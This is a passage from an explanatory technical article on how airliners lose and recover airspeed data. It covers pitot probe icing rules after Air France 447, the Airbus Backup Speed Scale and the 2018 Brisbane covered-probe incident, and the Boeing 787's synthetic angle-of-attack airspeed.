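(BEA prints 7.55, but its own formula gives 7.4.) They also adjust the air temperature so that the probe is equally warm. Certification authorities accept this method. It matches the amount of ice and the temperature, but not every other condition of flight at 35,000 feet. BEA notes that no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions a crew may meet.

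### A probe that replaced another probe

The A330 had already changed probes once because of ice, as BEA's history of the parts shows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2001 | France's civil aviation authority orders airlines to replace the A330's original Goodrich 0851GR probes with either the Goodrich 0851HL or the Thales C16195AA by the end of 2003 |
| September 2007 | Airbus recommends replacing the C16195AA with a newer Thales probe, the C16195BA, describing it as better with water and in severe icing |
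| November 2008 | Airbus revises the recommendation and no longer mentions an improvement in icing |
| February 2009 | Thales compares its two probes in severe icing and finds the newer one better, but cannot reproduce every real condition |
| March 2009 | EASA decides not to make the change mandatory |
| June 2009 | Air France 447 crashes with C16195AA probes |

The 2001 order was a response to lost airspeed readings, which investigators attributed to ice crystals, water or both. One of the two approved replacements then had the same problem. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten operators reported to Airbus 16 cruise incidents in which at least two probes might have been blocked. Nine of these were in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase. After two such events, the director of Air Caraïbes decided to fit the newer probe to his whole A330 fleet and asked the French authority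 for its position.

EASA and Airbus based their decision on the failure's "major" rating, which relied on crews following the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Under that rating, Airbus did not have to notify EASA of each incident.

At the end of August 2009, EASA ordered operators to remove the C16195AA probe from all A330s and A340s. It required Goodrich probes in at least the captain's and standby positions and allowed the newer Thales probe in the first officer's. Fitting two designs makes it less likely that one cloud will block all three probes, but a cloud that blocks both Goodrich probes can still cause the median vote to select a wrong airspeed.

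### The rule of November 2014

The American rule originated before the Air France 447 accident. In 1994 an ATR 72 turboprop crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, after drizzle-sized drops froze into a ridge on the wing behind the rubber de-icing boots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, asked for tests with larger drops and with mixtures of water and ice crystals. This led to the FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), which took effect on 5 January 2015. Two private citizens and the NTSB told the FAA they were disappointed it had taken so long.

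Section 25.1323 now requires every airspeed system to have "a heated pitot tube or an equivalent means of preventing malfunction" in four kinds of weather.

| Conditions | What the air contains | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix C | Supercooled cloud droplets | Mean drop diameter up to 40 microns in layer clouds |
| Appendix O | Freezing drizzle and freezing rain | Drizzle up to 22,000 feet, rain up to 12,000 feet |
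| Appendix D to Part 33 | Ice crystals, alone or mixed with supercooled water | Crystals of 50 to 200 microns, temperatures down to −60 °C |
| Heavy rain | Liquid drops of 1 to 2 millimetres | Up to 10,000 feet, from 1 gram per cubic metre over 100 km to 15 grams over 1 km |

The rain requirement also concerns ice, because water that does not drain properly from a tube after take-off can freeze as the aircraft climbs.

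Manufacturers may certify some smaller aircraft to detect freezing drizzle or rain and then leave it. The probes on those aircraft have to work only in the conditions for which the aircraft is approved, including those it must escape. The ice crystal requirement has no such option and covers all of Appendix D for every new large aircraft.

The FAA's 2010 proposal contained a separate table of ice crystal conditions for pitot probes, narrower than the one in the final rule. Airbus, Boeing and two industry associations objected that the table left out known cases of pitot icing, which BEA had published in an interim report on Air France 447. EASA made the same point, and Canada's regulator asked for the conditions at −60 °C. The FAA agreed and replaced the table with Appendix D, the envelope it was adopting for engines.

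The new Section 25.1324 sets the same requirements for angle-of-attack sensors, which can also freeze. Static sensors have to meet only Appendices C and O. EASA wanted a single section for all external probes, including those that measure air temperature, which the computers need to calculate true airspeed. It also asked for a rule on failing pitot heaters, because the monitoring on some aircraft does not detect a weak one. The FAA rejected both requests as beyond the scope of its proposal and noted that a general rule already requires a warning when a fault creates an unsafe condition.

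In Europe, the ice crystal envelope is Appendix P of CS-25, EASA's standard for large aircraft. EASA added it with Amendment 16 in 2015, and its own version of 25.1324 covers external flight probes in general. In the American Part 25, sections 25.1323 and 25.1324 refer to the envelope in Part 33, the engine rules, instead of repeating it. *Icing Certification*, an overview of these standards, is therefore misleading when it says that Part 25 had no corresponding change. A separate equipment standard for the probes, C16b in both the American and European series, also added ice crystals to the tests a probe must pass before any manufacturer installs it.

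### How much ice the envelope assumes

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 33* (2014) gives the envelope's altitudes, temperatures and water contents as charts, and describes the calculation behind them. The calculation assumes that air at 90% relative humidity rises from sea level inside a storm, and that its vapour condenses and freezes as it cools. The appendix multiplies the resulting water concentration by 0.65 to get the value for a cloud 17.4 nautical miles (32 km) long.

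An example with an assumed surface temperature of 27 °C shows the steps:

1. At sea level, each kilogram of dry air carries about 20.4 grams of water vapour.
2. If the air rises to 35,000 feet without mixing with its surroundings, it cools to about −37 °C. Only 0.5 grams remain as vapour, so 19.9 grams have turned to ice.
3. A cubic metre of air at that height weighs about 0.35 kilograms, so it contains 19.9 × 0.35 = 7.0 grams of ice.
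4. Over the standard cloud length, the value is 7.0 × 0.65 = 4.5 grams per cubic metre.

The appendix treats all of this water as ice crystals below −20 °C. Between 0 and −20 °C, up to 1 gram per cubic metre can be supercooled liquid in clouds up to 50 nautical miles long, and up to 0.5 grams per cubic metre in longer clouds.

An aircraft cruises at about 240 metres per second, so in this cloud roughly 0.11 grams of ice reach each square centimetre of a probe's opening every second. Melting it takes about 36 watts per square centimetre, not counting the heat needed to warm the ice to 0 °C. Most of a heater's output goes into the cold air rushing past the tube, which limits how much is left to melt ice.

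The concentration may also be higher at the probe than in the cloud. Canada's National Research Council raised this point, and the FAA accepted that manufacturers must allow for the effect of the fuselage. Applying a factor of 1.5, the lowest that Airbus used for droplets, raises the example from 4.5 to 6.8 grams. The FAA also agreed that tests at sea-level pressure might be too lenient for ice crystals. Since no facility could reproduce the full range of conditions, it left manufacturers to combine tunnel tests with computer models of the airflow.

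### The same crystals in an engine

Crystals bounce off the cold inlet and fan of a jet engine, as they do off the nose of a probe. Further inside, the compressor heats the air above freezing, so some crystals melt and wet the metal. The film of water catches more crystals, and their melting draws heat from the metal until it cools to 0 °C and ice begins to grow. Designers once thought this part of the engine was too warm for ice. The ice can disturb the airflow until the compressor stalls. It can also break loose and damage blades or put out the flame in the combustor.

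Unlike a blocked probe, a damaged compressor does not recover once the cloud thins. The engine rule, section 33.68, requires that ice in Appendix D conditions not cause a stall, a flameout, a loss of control of the engine, or an "unacceptable" loss of power at any power setting used in flight, down to idle in descent. This allows some temporary loss of power. The probe rule has no equivalent allowance and requires a means of preventing malfunction.

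Engine makers must run engine tests for certain ordinary icing conditions, but for ice crystals they may use tests, analysis or both. The engine maker Honeywell asked the FAA to remove Appendix D until test facilities caught up, arguing that companies would otherwise have to send crews looking for dangerous clouds. The FAA agreed that test capability was limited but kept the appendix. Until better tools exist, a manufacturer can compare its design with engines that have had ice crystal events in service and show that its own would do better. This is weaker proof than a test because it can identify only design features that have already caused trouble.

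The probe maker Goodrich suggested certifying engines on the basis that crews would detect ice crystals and leave the area, as some smaller aircraft are allowed to do with freezing drizzle. The FAA refused because it did not believe that crews could detect crystals in time. One sign of crystals is a false temperature reading from a frozen probe. In events collected by an industry working group, Airbus found that almost half of the engine problems occurred within 10 nautical miles of such a reading, or about 77 seconds of flight for an airliner. Airbus took this as evidence that short clouds were the most dangerous. The FAA concluded instead that the ice in the engine was often already far advanced by the time the temperature reading went wrong. Many engines also had trouble without any false temperature reading.

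For engines already in service, regulators nevertheless relied on avoidance. In November 2013, after several engines had lost thrust near thunderstorms, the FAA ordered crews of Boeing 787s and 747-8s with General Electric GEnx engines to avoid ice crystal conditions. Boeing told airlines to keep 50 nautical miles away from storms that might contain them. The order could take effect at once, unlike a new engine design, but it required crews to recognise these clouds from a distance, when the FAA thought they could not reliably detect them from inside. The 787 has also lost its airspeed readings in such clouds.

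### Testing the envelope in real storms

Appendix D began as a theoretical model. When Boeing and two industry groups asked the FAA to expand it to cover newer incidents, the FAA replied that it knew of only one loss of airspeed at or just beyond the envelope's altitude and temperature limits. Nobody had measured how much ice the cloud held in that event. The FAA decided to wait for flight data.

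Research aircraft collected those data in 2014 and 2015 for two linked programmes, the European High Altitude Ice Crystals (HAIC) and the North American High Ice Water Content (HIWC). They made 54 flights from two tropical bases and one subtropical base, crossing about 115 storm clouds between roughly 17,000 and 39,000 feet. The 472 measuring runs covered about 29,600 nautical miles and averaged 63 nautical miles each, more than three times the standard cloud length. Researchers aimed for temperatures around −10, −30, −40 and −50 °C and recorded the quantities the appendix specifies: total water, crystal size and the share of supercooled liquid.

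These measurements are a far better basis than the service incidents, where nobody had measured the ice. However, the coldest runs were at about −55 °C, so the cold end of the envelope, which the Canadian regulator had argued for, still rests mostly on theory. Regulators meant to use the measurements to reassess both Appendix D and its European counterpart, but the American text has not changed. The Code of Federal Regulations current in December 2025 lists only the original November 2014 amendment for Appendix D.

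### The aircraft the rules leave out

The NTSB wanted some of the new requirements to apply to aircraft already in service, mainly those that shed ice with inflatable boots and could encounter freezing drizzle. The FAA declined to apply the rule to any existing aircraft. Its view was that new standards are meant to make new designs safer, and that an unsafe condition in an existing fleet should be handled through an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order for a particular aircraft type.

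The A330 and the 787 were certified before 2015, so neither had to show that its probes work throughout Appendix D. Their protection against ice crystals comes from the tests done for their certification, from directives such as EASA's 2009 order, and from any better probes their operators have fitted since. Under section 25.903, a new aircraft may still use engines that meet the 1974 or 1984 version of the icing rule if their service record shows no unsafe icing, but the engines as installed must work throughout Appendix D.

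## The Airbus Backup Speed Scale

Better pitot probes make it rarer for an airliner to lose all its airspeed readings at once, but ice is only one cause, so crews still need a backup. Airbus developed the Backup Speed Scale (BUSS) to replace the traditional tables of pitch and thrust. It takes the place of the normal airspeed scale on both pilots' main displays and shows coloured bands instead of a figure in knots. It uses data from the angle-of-attack vanes, so a blocked pitot probe does not affect it.

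Kingsley-Jones, in *Flight International*, quotes Airbus vice-president Jean-Michel Roy as saying that Airbus introduced the scale because contamination had affected the air data on some A330s and A340s and the system could not isolate the faulty source. The scale is standard on the A380. It has been an option on the A330 and A340 since 2006 and on the A320 family since 2007, according to the ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022), which investigates a flight that depended on the scale. The ATSB also cites a press report that put the price at about €300,000 per aircraft in 2010.

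### Why an angle can stand in for a speed

The lift of a wing depends on the density of the air (ρ), the speed through it (V), the wing area (S) and the lift coefficient (C_L), a number that rises with angle of attack until the wing stalls. Lift equals the aircraft's weight (W) multiplied by the load factor (n):

nW = ½ ρ V² S C_L

Solving for speed gives:

V = √(2nW / (ρ S C_L))

At a given weight, load factor and air density, each speed requires one lift coefficient, which corresponds to one angle of attack for a given slat and flap setting. A computer given the weight could convert that angle to a speed in knots, as some newer systems do. The Backup Speed Scale doesn't need the weight because it shows only whether the speed is safe.

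The weight drops out because the stalling speed V_s obeys the same formula, with the wing's maximum lift coefficient in place of C_L. Dividing one by the other leaves:

V / V_s = √(C_Lmax / C_L)

Weight, density, load factor and wing area cancel in the ratio of flying speed to stalling speed. A wing at 59% of its maximum lift coefficient is flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed, whether the aircraft is full or nearly empty. At 30 degrees of bank, the load factor is 1.15 and the stalling speed is about 7% higher, but the same angle of attack still corresponds to 1.3 times the stalling speed without correction.

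The fast end of the range is harder to define by angle of attack. A structural limit, such as the maximum speed for a flap setting, is a fixed airspeed, but the corresponding angle changes with weight. At the same angle of attack, an A330 weighing 150 tonnes flies 16% slower than one weighing 211.5 tonnes. A single fast edge for all weights therefore has to suit the heaviest aircraft. Lighter ones then stay safely below the limit but lose part of the speed range they could have used.

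### What one degree is worth

Any error in the lift coefficient produces an error in the speed inferred from it. Taking logarithms of the formula for V and differentiating, with everything else constant, gives the rule for small changes:

dV / V = −½ × dC_L / C_L

An error of 10% in lift coefficient therefore produces an error of 5% in speed. One degree of angle of attack changes the lift coefficient by about 0.1 in most conditions, so a one-degree error affects the speed far more when the coefficient is small, as it is in cruise.

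Flight 447 weighed 205.5 tonnes, or about 2.02 million newtons, when its airspeed indications failed. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, the dynamic pressure (½ρV²) is about 10,700 newtons per square metre, and an A330 has about 362 square metres of wing. Dividing the weight by the pressure and the area gives a lift coefficient of 0.52. If each degree of angle of attack changes the lift coefficient by 0.1, one degree corresponds to ½ × 0.1 / 0.52, or 9.6% of the speed. The landing in the table is by 9M-MTK, the aircraft the ATSB investigated, in nearly calm air.

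| Quantity | Cruise at 35,000 feet | Landing at Brisbane |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 205.5 tonnes | 211.5 tonnes |
| Speed | 272 knots | 152 knots |
| Dynamic pressure | 10,700 N/m² | 3,700 N/m² |
| Lift coefficient | 0.52 | 1.53 |
| Speed change for one degree | 26 knots | 5 knots |
| Vertical gust that changes the angle by one degree | 4.1 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

These results are close to the BEA's 25 and 5 knots. The small-change rule slightly overstates the cruise figure, and the full formula gives 23 knots for a one-degree increase.

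In cruise, the usable range of angle of attack is only about two degrees wide, which leaves little room for a coloured scale. The stall warning is about 1.5 degrees above the cruise angle, while the A330's maximum operating Mach number of 0.86 needs a lift coefficient of 0.45, which takes about 0.7 degrees less than at Mach 0.8. A vertical gust of 4 metres per second moves the vane by about one degree without changing the speed, and such gusts are common near the storm clouds that block pitot probes. On approach, an aircraft flying at the usual minimum of 1.23 times its stalling speed is about eight degrees below the stall, so a pilot can ignore the one-degree change caused by a gust of 1.4 metres per second.

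Without pitot pressure, the scale also lacks the Mach number it would need to move its bands as the stalling angle changes. A pilot gave this explanation when Remus T (2013), in *The Airbus Back Up Speed Scale (BUSS)*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, asked why Airbus restricts the scale to altitudes below 25,000 feet. Under the crew manual quoted there, pilots below that height switch off all three ADRs and fly by the coloured bands. Above it, they must leave one ADR on, which keeps the scale off the screen, and use the pitch and thrust tables. Even if flight 447 had carried the scale, its crew could not have used it at 35,000 feet under this rule.

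Air France had considered the option and decided against it. A post in PPRuNe's *AF 447 Thread No. 6* reproduces the airline's reasons. One was that the indication is unstable and hard to use in strong turbulence at high altitude, which the calculation above supports. Another was that a crew that had switched off the ADRs could not use them again during the flight.

### The display and how to switch it on

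A pilot flies with the scale by adjusting pitch and thrust to keep a pointer in the green band, which Roy summarized as "fly the green". The bands depend on the position of the slats and flaps, because these change both the lift at a given angle of attack and the angle at which the wing stalls. Speed brakes also change the relationship between angle of attack and speed, but the scale does not allow for them, so pilots are not allowed to use them. When pilots move the flaps or landing gear, the procedure is to keep the wings level and the pointer in a particular part of the green band.

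The scale appears when a pilot switches off all three ADRs. That step comes late in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which Airbus sets out in order:

1. If the flight is in danger, the crew carries out the memory items.
2. They level off and compare the speed indications.
3. If they can identify the faulty ADR, they switch it off and continue with the others.
4. If they cannot, or if all the speeds are wrong, they switch off all three ADRs and use the scale.

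Before the scale existed, the crew's last step was to switch off two ADRs and keep one. They could not trust its airspeed, but the ADRs also processed the angle-of-attack vane readings, so switching off all three would have stopped the stall warning. It would also have disabled the scale, which needs the angle of attack. Airbus solved this with a new version of the air data inertial reference unit that passes angle-of-attack data through the inertial part, so the crew can switch off all three ADRs and still have a stall warning.

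Other functions do depend on the ADRs, however, and the crew gives them up.

| Function | With all three ADRs off |
|---|---|
| Airspeed | Coloured bands on both main displays; the standby instrument keeps its own speed scale |
| Altitude | GPS altitude replaces barometric altitude |
| Stall warning | Works |
| Autopilot and autothrust | Unavailable, because they need two valid ADRs |
| Speed brakes | Pilots must not use them |
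| Cabin pressure | Pilots control it by hand |
| Landing gear | Extends only by gravity, and the main gear doors stay open |
| Nose wheel steering | Unavailable after landing |

A blocked pitot probe causes only small errors in barometric altitude, but switching to the backup scale replaces that reading with GPS altitude. GPS measures geometric height, while air traffic controllers separate aircraft by pressure altitude, and the two can differ by hundreds of feet.

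According to the Airbus crew manual, as quoted in a PPRuNe post (2017), activation of the original scale "is not reversible". The ATSB describes this as a rule of procedure. The ADRs keep working after they are switched off, but other systems cannot use their data, and no procedure lets a crew switch the ADRs on again before landing. One pilot on the forum suggested a practical reason: with all the ADRs off, a crew cannot tell that the airspeeds have recovered. The standby instrument still shows a speed from its own probe, but the pilots have no second measured airspeed to compare it with.

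The rule suits lasting failures better than brief ones. A probe blocked by an insect nest or a cover stays blocked until the aircraft lands, but a crew that switched off the ADRs because of brief icing would lose good data for the rest of the flight.

Airbus introduced some automatic monitoring of the ADRs along with the scale. In certain cases of unreliable airspeed, the fault screen now shows a message that all three ADRs have failed and an instruction to switch them off. The monitoring does not cover every failure, and in July 2018 a crew had to work out the problem themselves.

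### Three covered probes at Brisbane

9M-MTK, a Malaysia Airlines A330-300, was due to fly from Brisbane to Kuala Lumpur on the night of 18 July 2018 with 14 crew and 215 passengers. Keyhole wasps, a species from the Caribbean and South America, live at Brisbane Airport and build mud nests in small openings. Australia's aviation regulator had warned that wasps could block a pitot tube in around 20 minutes. Engineers at the airport often cover the pitot probes while an aircraft is at the gate, and a local support engineer covered this aircraft's probes soon after it arrived.

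Malaysia Airlines had recently resumed flights to Brisbane. Its travelling engineer did not know about the practice of fitting pitot covers, and its pilots had never seen them in normal operations. The support engineer reported telling the travelling engineer about the covers, but the travelling engineer was reading the aircraft's records at the time and later did not remember this. Five exterior inspections should have caught the error.

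| Inspection | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Ground handlers | Nobody did it |
| Maintenance | Travelling engineer | The engineer saw the covers, meant to ask about them and forgot |
| Before departure | Engineers | Nobody did it, as each engineer expected someone else to |
| Pilot's walk-around | Captain | The captain shone a torch briefly at one left-hand probe and did not inspect the right side |
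| At dispatch | Dispatch coordinator | The coordinator assumed that a colleague had done it |

The pilots also had a checklist item on landing gear pins and covers, and the first officer answered "removed". The support engineer had gone to help with another aircraft and returned at about 23:20, two minutes after 9M-MTK had left the gate.

The first officer flew the take-off, and the captain monitored the instruments.

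| Time | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:16 | 50 knots | A red flag replaces the speed scale on both main displays |
| 23:31:18 | 57 knots | The captain says "speed, speed", much more quietly than usual |
| 23:31:28 | 100 knots | The captain makes the routine 100-knot call, and the first officer reacts with surprise |
| 23:31:43 | 153 knots | The aircraft passes V1, the highest speed at which the crew can safely begin to reject the take-off |
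| 23:31:46 | 162 knots | The first officer begins to raise the nose |
| 23:31:51 | 175 knots | The main wheels leave the runway |
| 23:31:53 | 179 knots | A chime sounds, with a message that the autothrust is off |

The pilots had 12 seconds between the red flag and 100 knots. Above that speed, Airbus advises crews to stop only for a few serious failures. The ATSB found that the captain had noticed the problem almost at once but did not state it clearly, and that the first officer probably did not look at the airspeed until the 100-knot call. They then exchanged a few half-finished phrases while the aircraft accelerated by another 50 knots. Neither pilot later remembered seeing anything wrong before 100 knots. Both had practised unreliable airspeed and rejected take-offs in the simulator, but only separately.

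No alarm sounded during the take-off run because the monitoring was designed to detect other kinds of failure. One message appears when an airspeed differs from the median by more than 16 knots, but only if all the speeds are above 30 knots, which they were not. Another warns of a disagreement between the last two ADRs, but the aircraft suppresses it during take-off. Messages about ADR faults concern the computers, not the probes. The red flags were therefore the only warning that all three airspeeds were missing, and the pilots had to notice them.

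### Eleven minutes without a speed

The first officer used the aircraft's position on the runway to help judge when to lift the nose, and raised it at almost exactly the planned speed. The flight control computers rejected all three ADRs at lift-off and changed to alternate law. The message about the change appeared only at 1,500 feet, because the aircraft holds back such messages just after take-off.

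The memory items called for 15 degrees of pitch and full thrust. The first officer set about 13 degrees and the next lower thrust setting, partly to avoid striking the tail on the runway, and reduced the pitch to about 9 degrees at 700 feet. The procedure also requires an announcement of unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot made one. The ATSB criticises them for switching the first officer's display to ADR 3 to look for the fault before they had completed the memory items. The aircraft stayed well clear of a stall, but it probably exceeded the flap speed limit by up to 14 knots as it climbed through 4,000 feet with the flaps still out for take-off.

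The tower controller did not hear the first officer's urgency call, but a second call about 75 seconds later reached the departures controller. The crew levelled off at about 11,000 feet and circled east of the airport while they switched the displays between the three ADRs and compared the readings. They concluded either that all three were unusable or that they could not tell which ones were, and the next step in the procedure was the same in both cases.

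The pilots took care over switching off the ADRs because they could not undo it. They exchanged duties so that the captain flew while the first officer, who had 4,583 hours on the A330 to the captain's 555, carried out the procedure. The first officer read ahead to the next actions, went through the step again with the captain, and switched off the ADRs at 23:43, about eleven minutes after lift-off.

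The crew of 9M-MTK took off and climbed without stall protection and probably without a stall warning, although the angle-of-attack vanes worked throughout. The measured speeds were below 60 knots, the speed below which the warning was silenced on flight 447. Switching off the ADRs would have restored the warning, because the vane data would then have reached it through the inertial units.

### The return and the heavy landing

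For the next 50 minutes the scale was the crew's main speed reference. One pilot also read out pitch and thrust figures from the tables to the other, and the controller periodically gave them their ground speed. Air traffic control cleared them to fly anywhere between 10,000 and 12,000 feet while they prepared, which gave them room for any difference between GPS and pressure altitude.

The aircraft was carrying fuel for Kuala Lumpur and weighed about 211.5 tonnes on landing, 24.5 tonnes above its certified maximum landing weight. An A330 burns roughly six tonnes an hour, so burning off the excess would have meant flying for about four more hours without valid airspeed data. The crew chose to land overweight and asked for a final approach of 20 nautical miles so that they would have time to stabilise the aircraft.

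Airline policy was for the captain to fly in abnormal situations, but this captain handed control back to the more experienced first officer for the landing, to keep an overview of a situation neither had met before. They touched down at 00:33 at a ground speed of 152 knots, about 390 metres past the runway threshold, and stopped with 1,600 metres of runway left. The vertical load at touchdown was 1.26 g, within the design limits.

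Using the fallback caused the only damage to the aircraft itself. Because the ADRs were off, the crew had to lower the landing gear by gravity, which left the main gear doors open. Open doors normally clear the ground, but the aircraft's weight compressed the landing gear so far that the doors scraped along the runway. With no nose wheel steering and the doors touching the ground, the aircraft had to wait on the runway for a tug. The travelling engineer, who was on board as a passenger, went to the cockpit, leaned out of a side window and saw the covers.

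The ATSB judged the scale "highly effective in reducing flight crew workload" and thought it had probably made errors much less likely. The aircraft's speeds support this, though less clearly at the fast end of the range. The ATSB estimated that the aircraft exceeded a flap limit by up to 5 knots during the descent, when the scale was already on. The estimate relies on ground speed and wind data, so such a small excess may not be real.

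It was also an easy test because the night was clear, the wind was light, the vanes were clean, and the crew stayed far below 25,000 feet. They reached the scale only after the most dangerous part of the flight was over. The procedure relies on the crew being able to hold the aircraft steady for several minutes while they diagnose the fault, as these pilots did. Flight 447, by contrast, was in a stall about a minute after its autopilot disconnected.

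### Two iced vanes

Seven months before the Brisbane flight, European regulators addressed a weakness in the scale. Airbus had intended it to protect against false speeds in severe icing, but ice can also block the vanes. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0257R1* (2018) reports that a new investigation of blocked vanes found that the scale could show wrong information if ice affected two of them at the same time. Two bad vanes out of three are a majority, just as with pitot probes.

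A frozen angle-of-attack vane keeps indicating the angle at which it stuck. On an approach like the one at Brisbane, an aircraft that slowed from 152 to 132 knots would need about five degrees more angle of attack to hold its flight path. If the scale used readings from frozen vanes, its pointer would not move, and a pilot keeping it in the green would see a steady, safe indication while the aircraft approached the stall. The only clue would be that steadiness, which in smooth air looks like good flying. On the A330 the stall warning uses the highest valid angle, so one vane that still moved freely might trigger it, unless the computers had rejected that vane for disagreeing with the other two.

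EASA's directive covered A320 family aircraft that had the scale, from the A318 to the A321. It required airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual and inform their crews within 30 days of 29 December 2017. Airbus had already published the procedure in March 2017, in the instructions for a fault in all three ADRs. A revision in January 2018 corrected the list of affected aircraft, which had included some without the scale. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2018) required the same kind of manual change in the United States that February. A second American directive, published in the Federal Register (2018) in October, replaced it and covered more aircraft.

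Neither regulator required a change to the display, so it is left to pilots to detect a false scale, which they can do only with information that does not come from the vanes. The best check is the pitch and thrust tables that the scale was meant to replace, because they rely on inertial sensors and engine settings rather than probes in the airflow. The 9M-MTK crew used them alongside the scale. Comparing the two brings back some of the workload that the scale was supposed to remove, but in icing it is the only protection if the probes and vanes fail together. Systems that act on vane readings automatically carry a greater risk, since frozen vanes can make them push the nose down.

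### The reversible version

Airbus later developed a version that lets the crew return to normal air data instead of losing it until landing. This removes the other main drawback, the loss of the ADRs, to which Air France had objected. The European directive calls this version the "reversible BUSS" and exempts A320-family aircraft that have it, whether Airbus fitted it in production or the airline added it in service. The crew must, however, decide when to trust the airspeeds again, and speeds that agree can still be wrong.

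The reversible scale still depends on the angle-of-attack vanes. A later directive, EASA (2018), describes both versions as based on angle of attack and limits their use to below 25,000 feet. Airbus' *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements V12* (2026) now lists a digital back-up speed for the A330, which gives pilots a figure in knots.

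## Synthetic airspeed on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 computes a synthetic airspeed in knots from its angle-of-attack vanes and inertial units, alongside the speed it measures with pitot probes. Its computers compare the two and alert the crew to a large difference, so they can detect three blocked probes even when the probes agree with each other. The flight controls did not benefit in the same way. On at least three flights in 2014 and 2015, a 787 dropped to a simpler control mode in bad weather. On the best documented of these flights, this happened even though a synthetic speed was available to compare with the false one.

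### The voted speed and the AOA speed

According to the ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017), the 787 has three independent pitot-static systems. A fault detection system receives airspeed values from all three and sends a single value, the voted airspeed, to the pilots' main displays.

On an A330, a crew can catch a blocked probe by comparing the left and right airspeed displays. On the 787, both displays show the same voted speed, so if the vote is wrong, both are wrong. The computers instead compare the voted airspeed with the synthetic one, which the ATSB calls the AOA (angle of attack) speed. When the two differ significantly, the autopilot disconnects and the message AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE appears on the EICAS, Boeing's counterpart to the Airbus fault screen, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had no message that named the problem.

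The 787's pilots can also see the AOA speed. In *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe NASA simulator tests that used displays like the 787's. When ice blocked the simulated pitot and static systems, both main displays switched to AOA speed and GPS altitude. Boeing chose not to fit synthetic airspeed to the smaller 737 MAX.

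### How weight and lift become a speed

Boeing's *Alternative method to determine the air mass state of an aircraft*, a patent, sets out a way to compute such a speed. It does not tie the method to the 787, so the installed software may differ in detail. The method rearranges the lift equation used in the Airbus Backup Speed Scale to give dynamic pressure (q):

q = nW / (S × (C_L0 + ΔC_L + C_Lα × α))

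Weight (W), load factor (n) and wing area (S) are as before. The three terms in the inner bracket add up to the lift coefficient. C_L0 is its value at zero angle of attack, ΔC_L is the change due to slats, flaps and other moving surfaces, and C_Lα is the amount it rises for each degree of the measured angle, α. The calculation then runs in five steps:

1. Multiply the weight by the load factor from the inertial system, which gives the lift.
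2. Work out the lift coefficient from the vane reading and the positions of the surfaces.
3. Divide to get the dynamic pressure, and filter out rapid fluctuations.
4. Estimate static pressure from GPS altitude, assuming a standard atmosphere.
5. Convert the two pressures into a Mach number and then into calibrated airspeed.

These steps do not use pitot or static measurements directly. GPS altitude can differ from pressure altitude by 2,000 feet or more, but this has little effect on the computed speed. At Mach 0.85 and about 30,000 feet, each 1,000 feet of error changes it by less than 1.3 knots.

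Weight matters far more, and the Airbus scale does not use it. In the patent, the flight management computer calculates weight by adding the fuel on board to a zero-fuel weight that a dispatcher entered. Because the dispatcher can mistype that number, the aircraft checks the weight during the take-off roll. Near peak acceleration, while drag is still low, it divides thrust by acceleration to get a second estimate. If the two differ by less than about 15%, the computer accepts the entered value. Otherwise it assumes 90% of the maximum take-off weight and allows larger differences between speeds for a few minutes.

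That check catches only large mistakes. Speed varies with the square root of weight, so a 15% error in weight makes the synthetic speed about 7% wrong, or 18 knots for a 787 cruising at 259 knots. Boeing says the method is accurate to within about 5 knots for roughly 95% of readings, but a 4% error in weight would by itself make the speed about 5 knots wrong.

The patent also describes a second weight estimate, which the computer corrects in flight using the inertial angle of attack. This is roughly the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going, and in still air it equals the true angle of attack. The computer adjusts the weight estimate until the lift equation gives the same angle, doing so over about 1,000 seconds to average out vertical gusts. The estimate depends on measured dynamic pressure, so a false pitot reading could corrupt it. The patent limits the estimate's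 rate of change to about 20% above the fastest rate at which the aircraft can lose fuel, so that any such error builds up slowly. For the displayed speed, the patent uses the flight management computer's weight instead, accepting a small steady error to avoid relying on pitot data.

The same equation can also be used to calculate angle of attack from the pitot pressure, for comparison with the vane readings. If the two disagree, the equation alone cannot show whether the pitot probes or the vanes are wrong. The system described in the patent switches off the comparison on the ground and close to the stall, where lift no longer rises linearly with angle of attack, and relaxes or suspends it when the speed brakes are out. On Air France 447, the method would therefore have been most useful in the first minute of the emergency, before the aircraft stalled.

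### Seventeen seconds north of Darwin

On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar 787-8, VH-VKE, was flying from Melbourne to Singapore with 292 passengers and 10 crew. It was cruising at 40,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle on. The 2013 order to keep 787s away from ice crystals was in force, and the crew had been steering around any cloud that looked likely to contain them. About 250 nautical miles north of Darwin, an area of light rain with patches of turbulence appeared on the weather radar, too close to avoid.

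The crew switched on the seat-belt sign, and the turbulence increased from light to moderate. Both main displays then showed erratic speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and several messages appeared, including AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE and FLIGHT CONTROL MODE, which meant that the aircraft had switched from normal to secondary mode. All this happened within five seconds after the voted speed started to fall away from the AOA speed. The voted speed was normal again after about 17 seconds.

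Two separate tests lay behind the two messages.

| Test | What the computers examine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The difference between the voted speed and the AOA speed | AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE, and the autopilot disconnects |
| Lower limit | Whether the voted speed stays at or below a fixed threshold for a set time | FLIGHT CONTROL MODE, and the aircraft enters secondary mode |

The lower-limit test did not use the AOA speed. When the voted speed is at or below the limit, the computers treat the airspeed as missing, which Boeing calls "no computed data". This happened twice during the 17 seconds, each time for more than a tenth of a second, long enough to change the control mode. The AOA speed was an independent estimate good enough to show that the voted speed was false, but the flight controls did not fall back on it.

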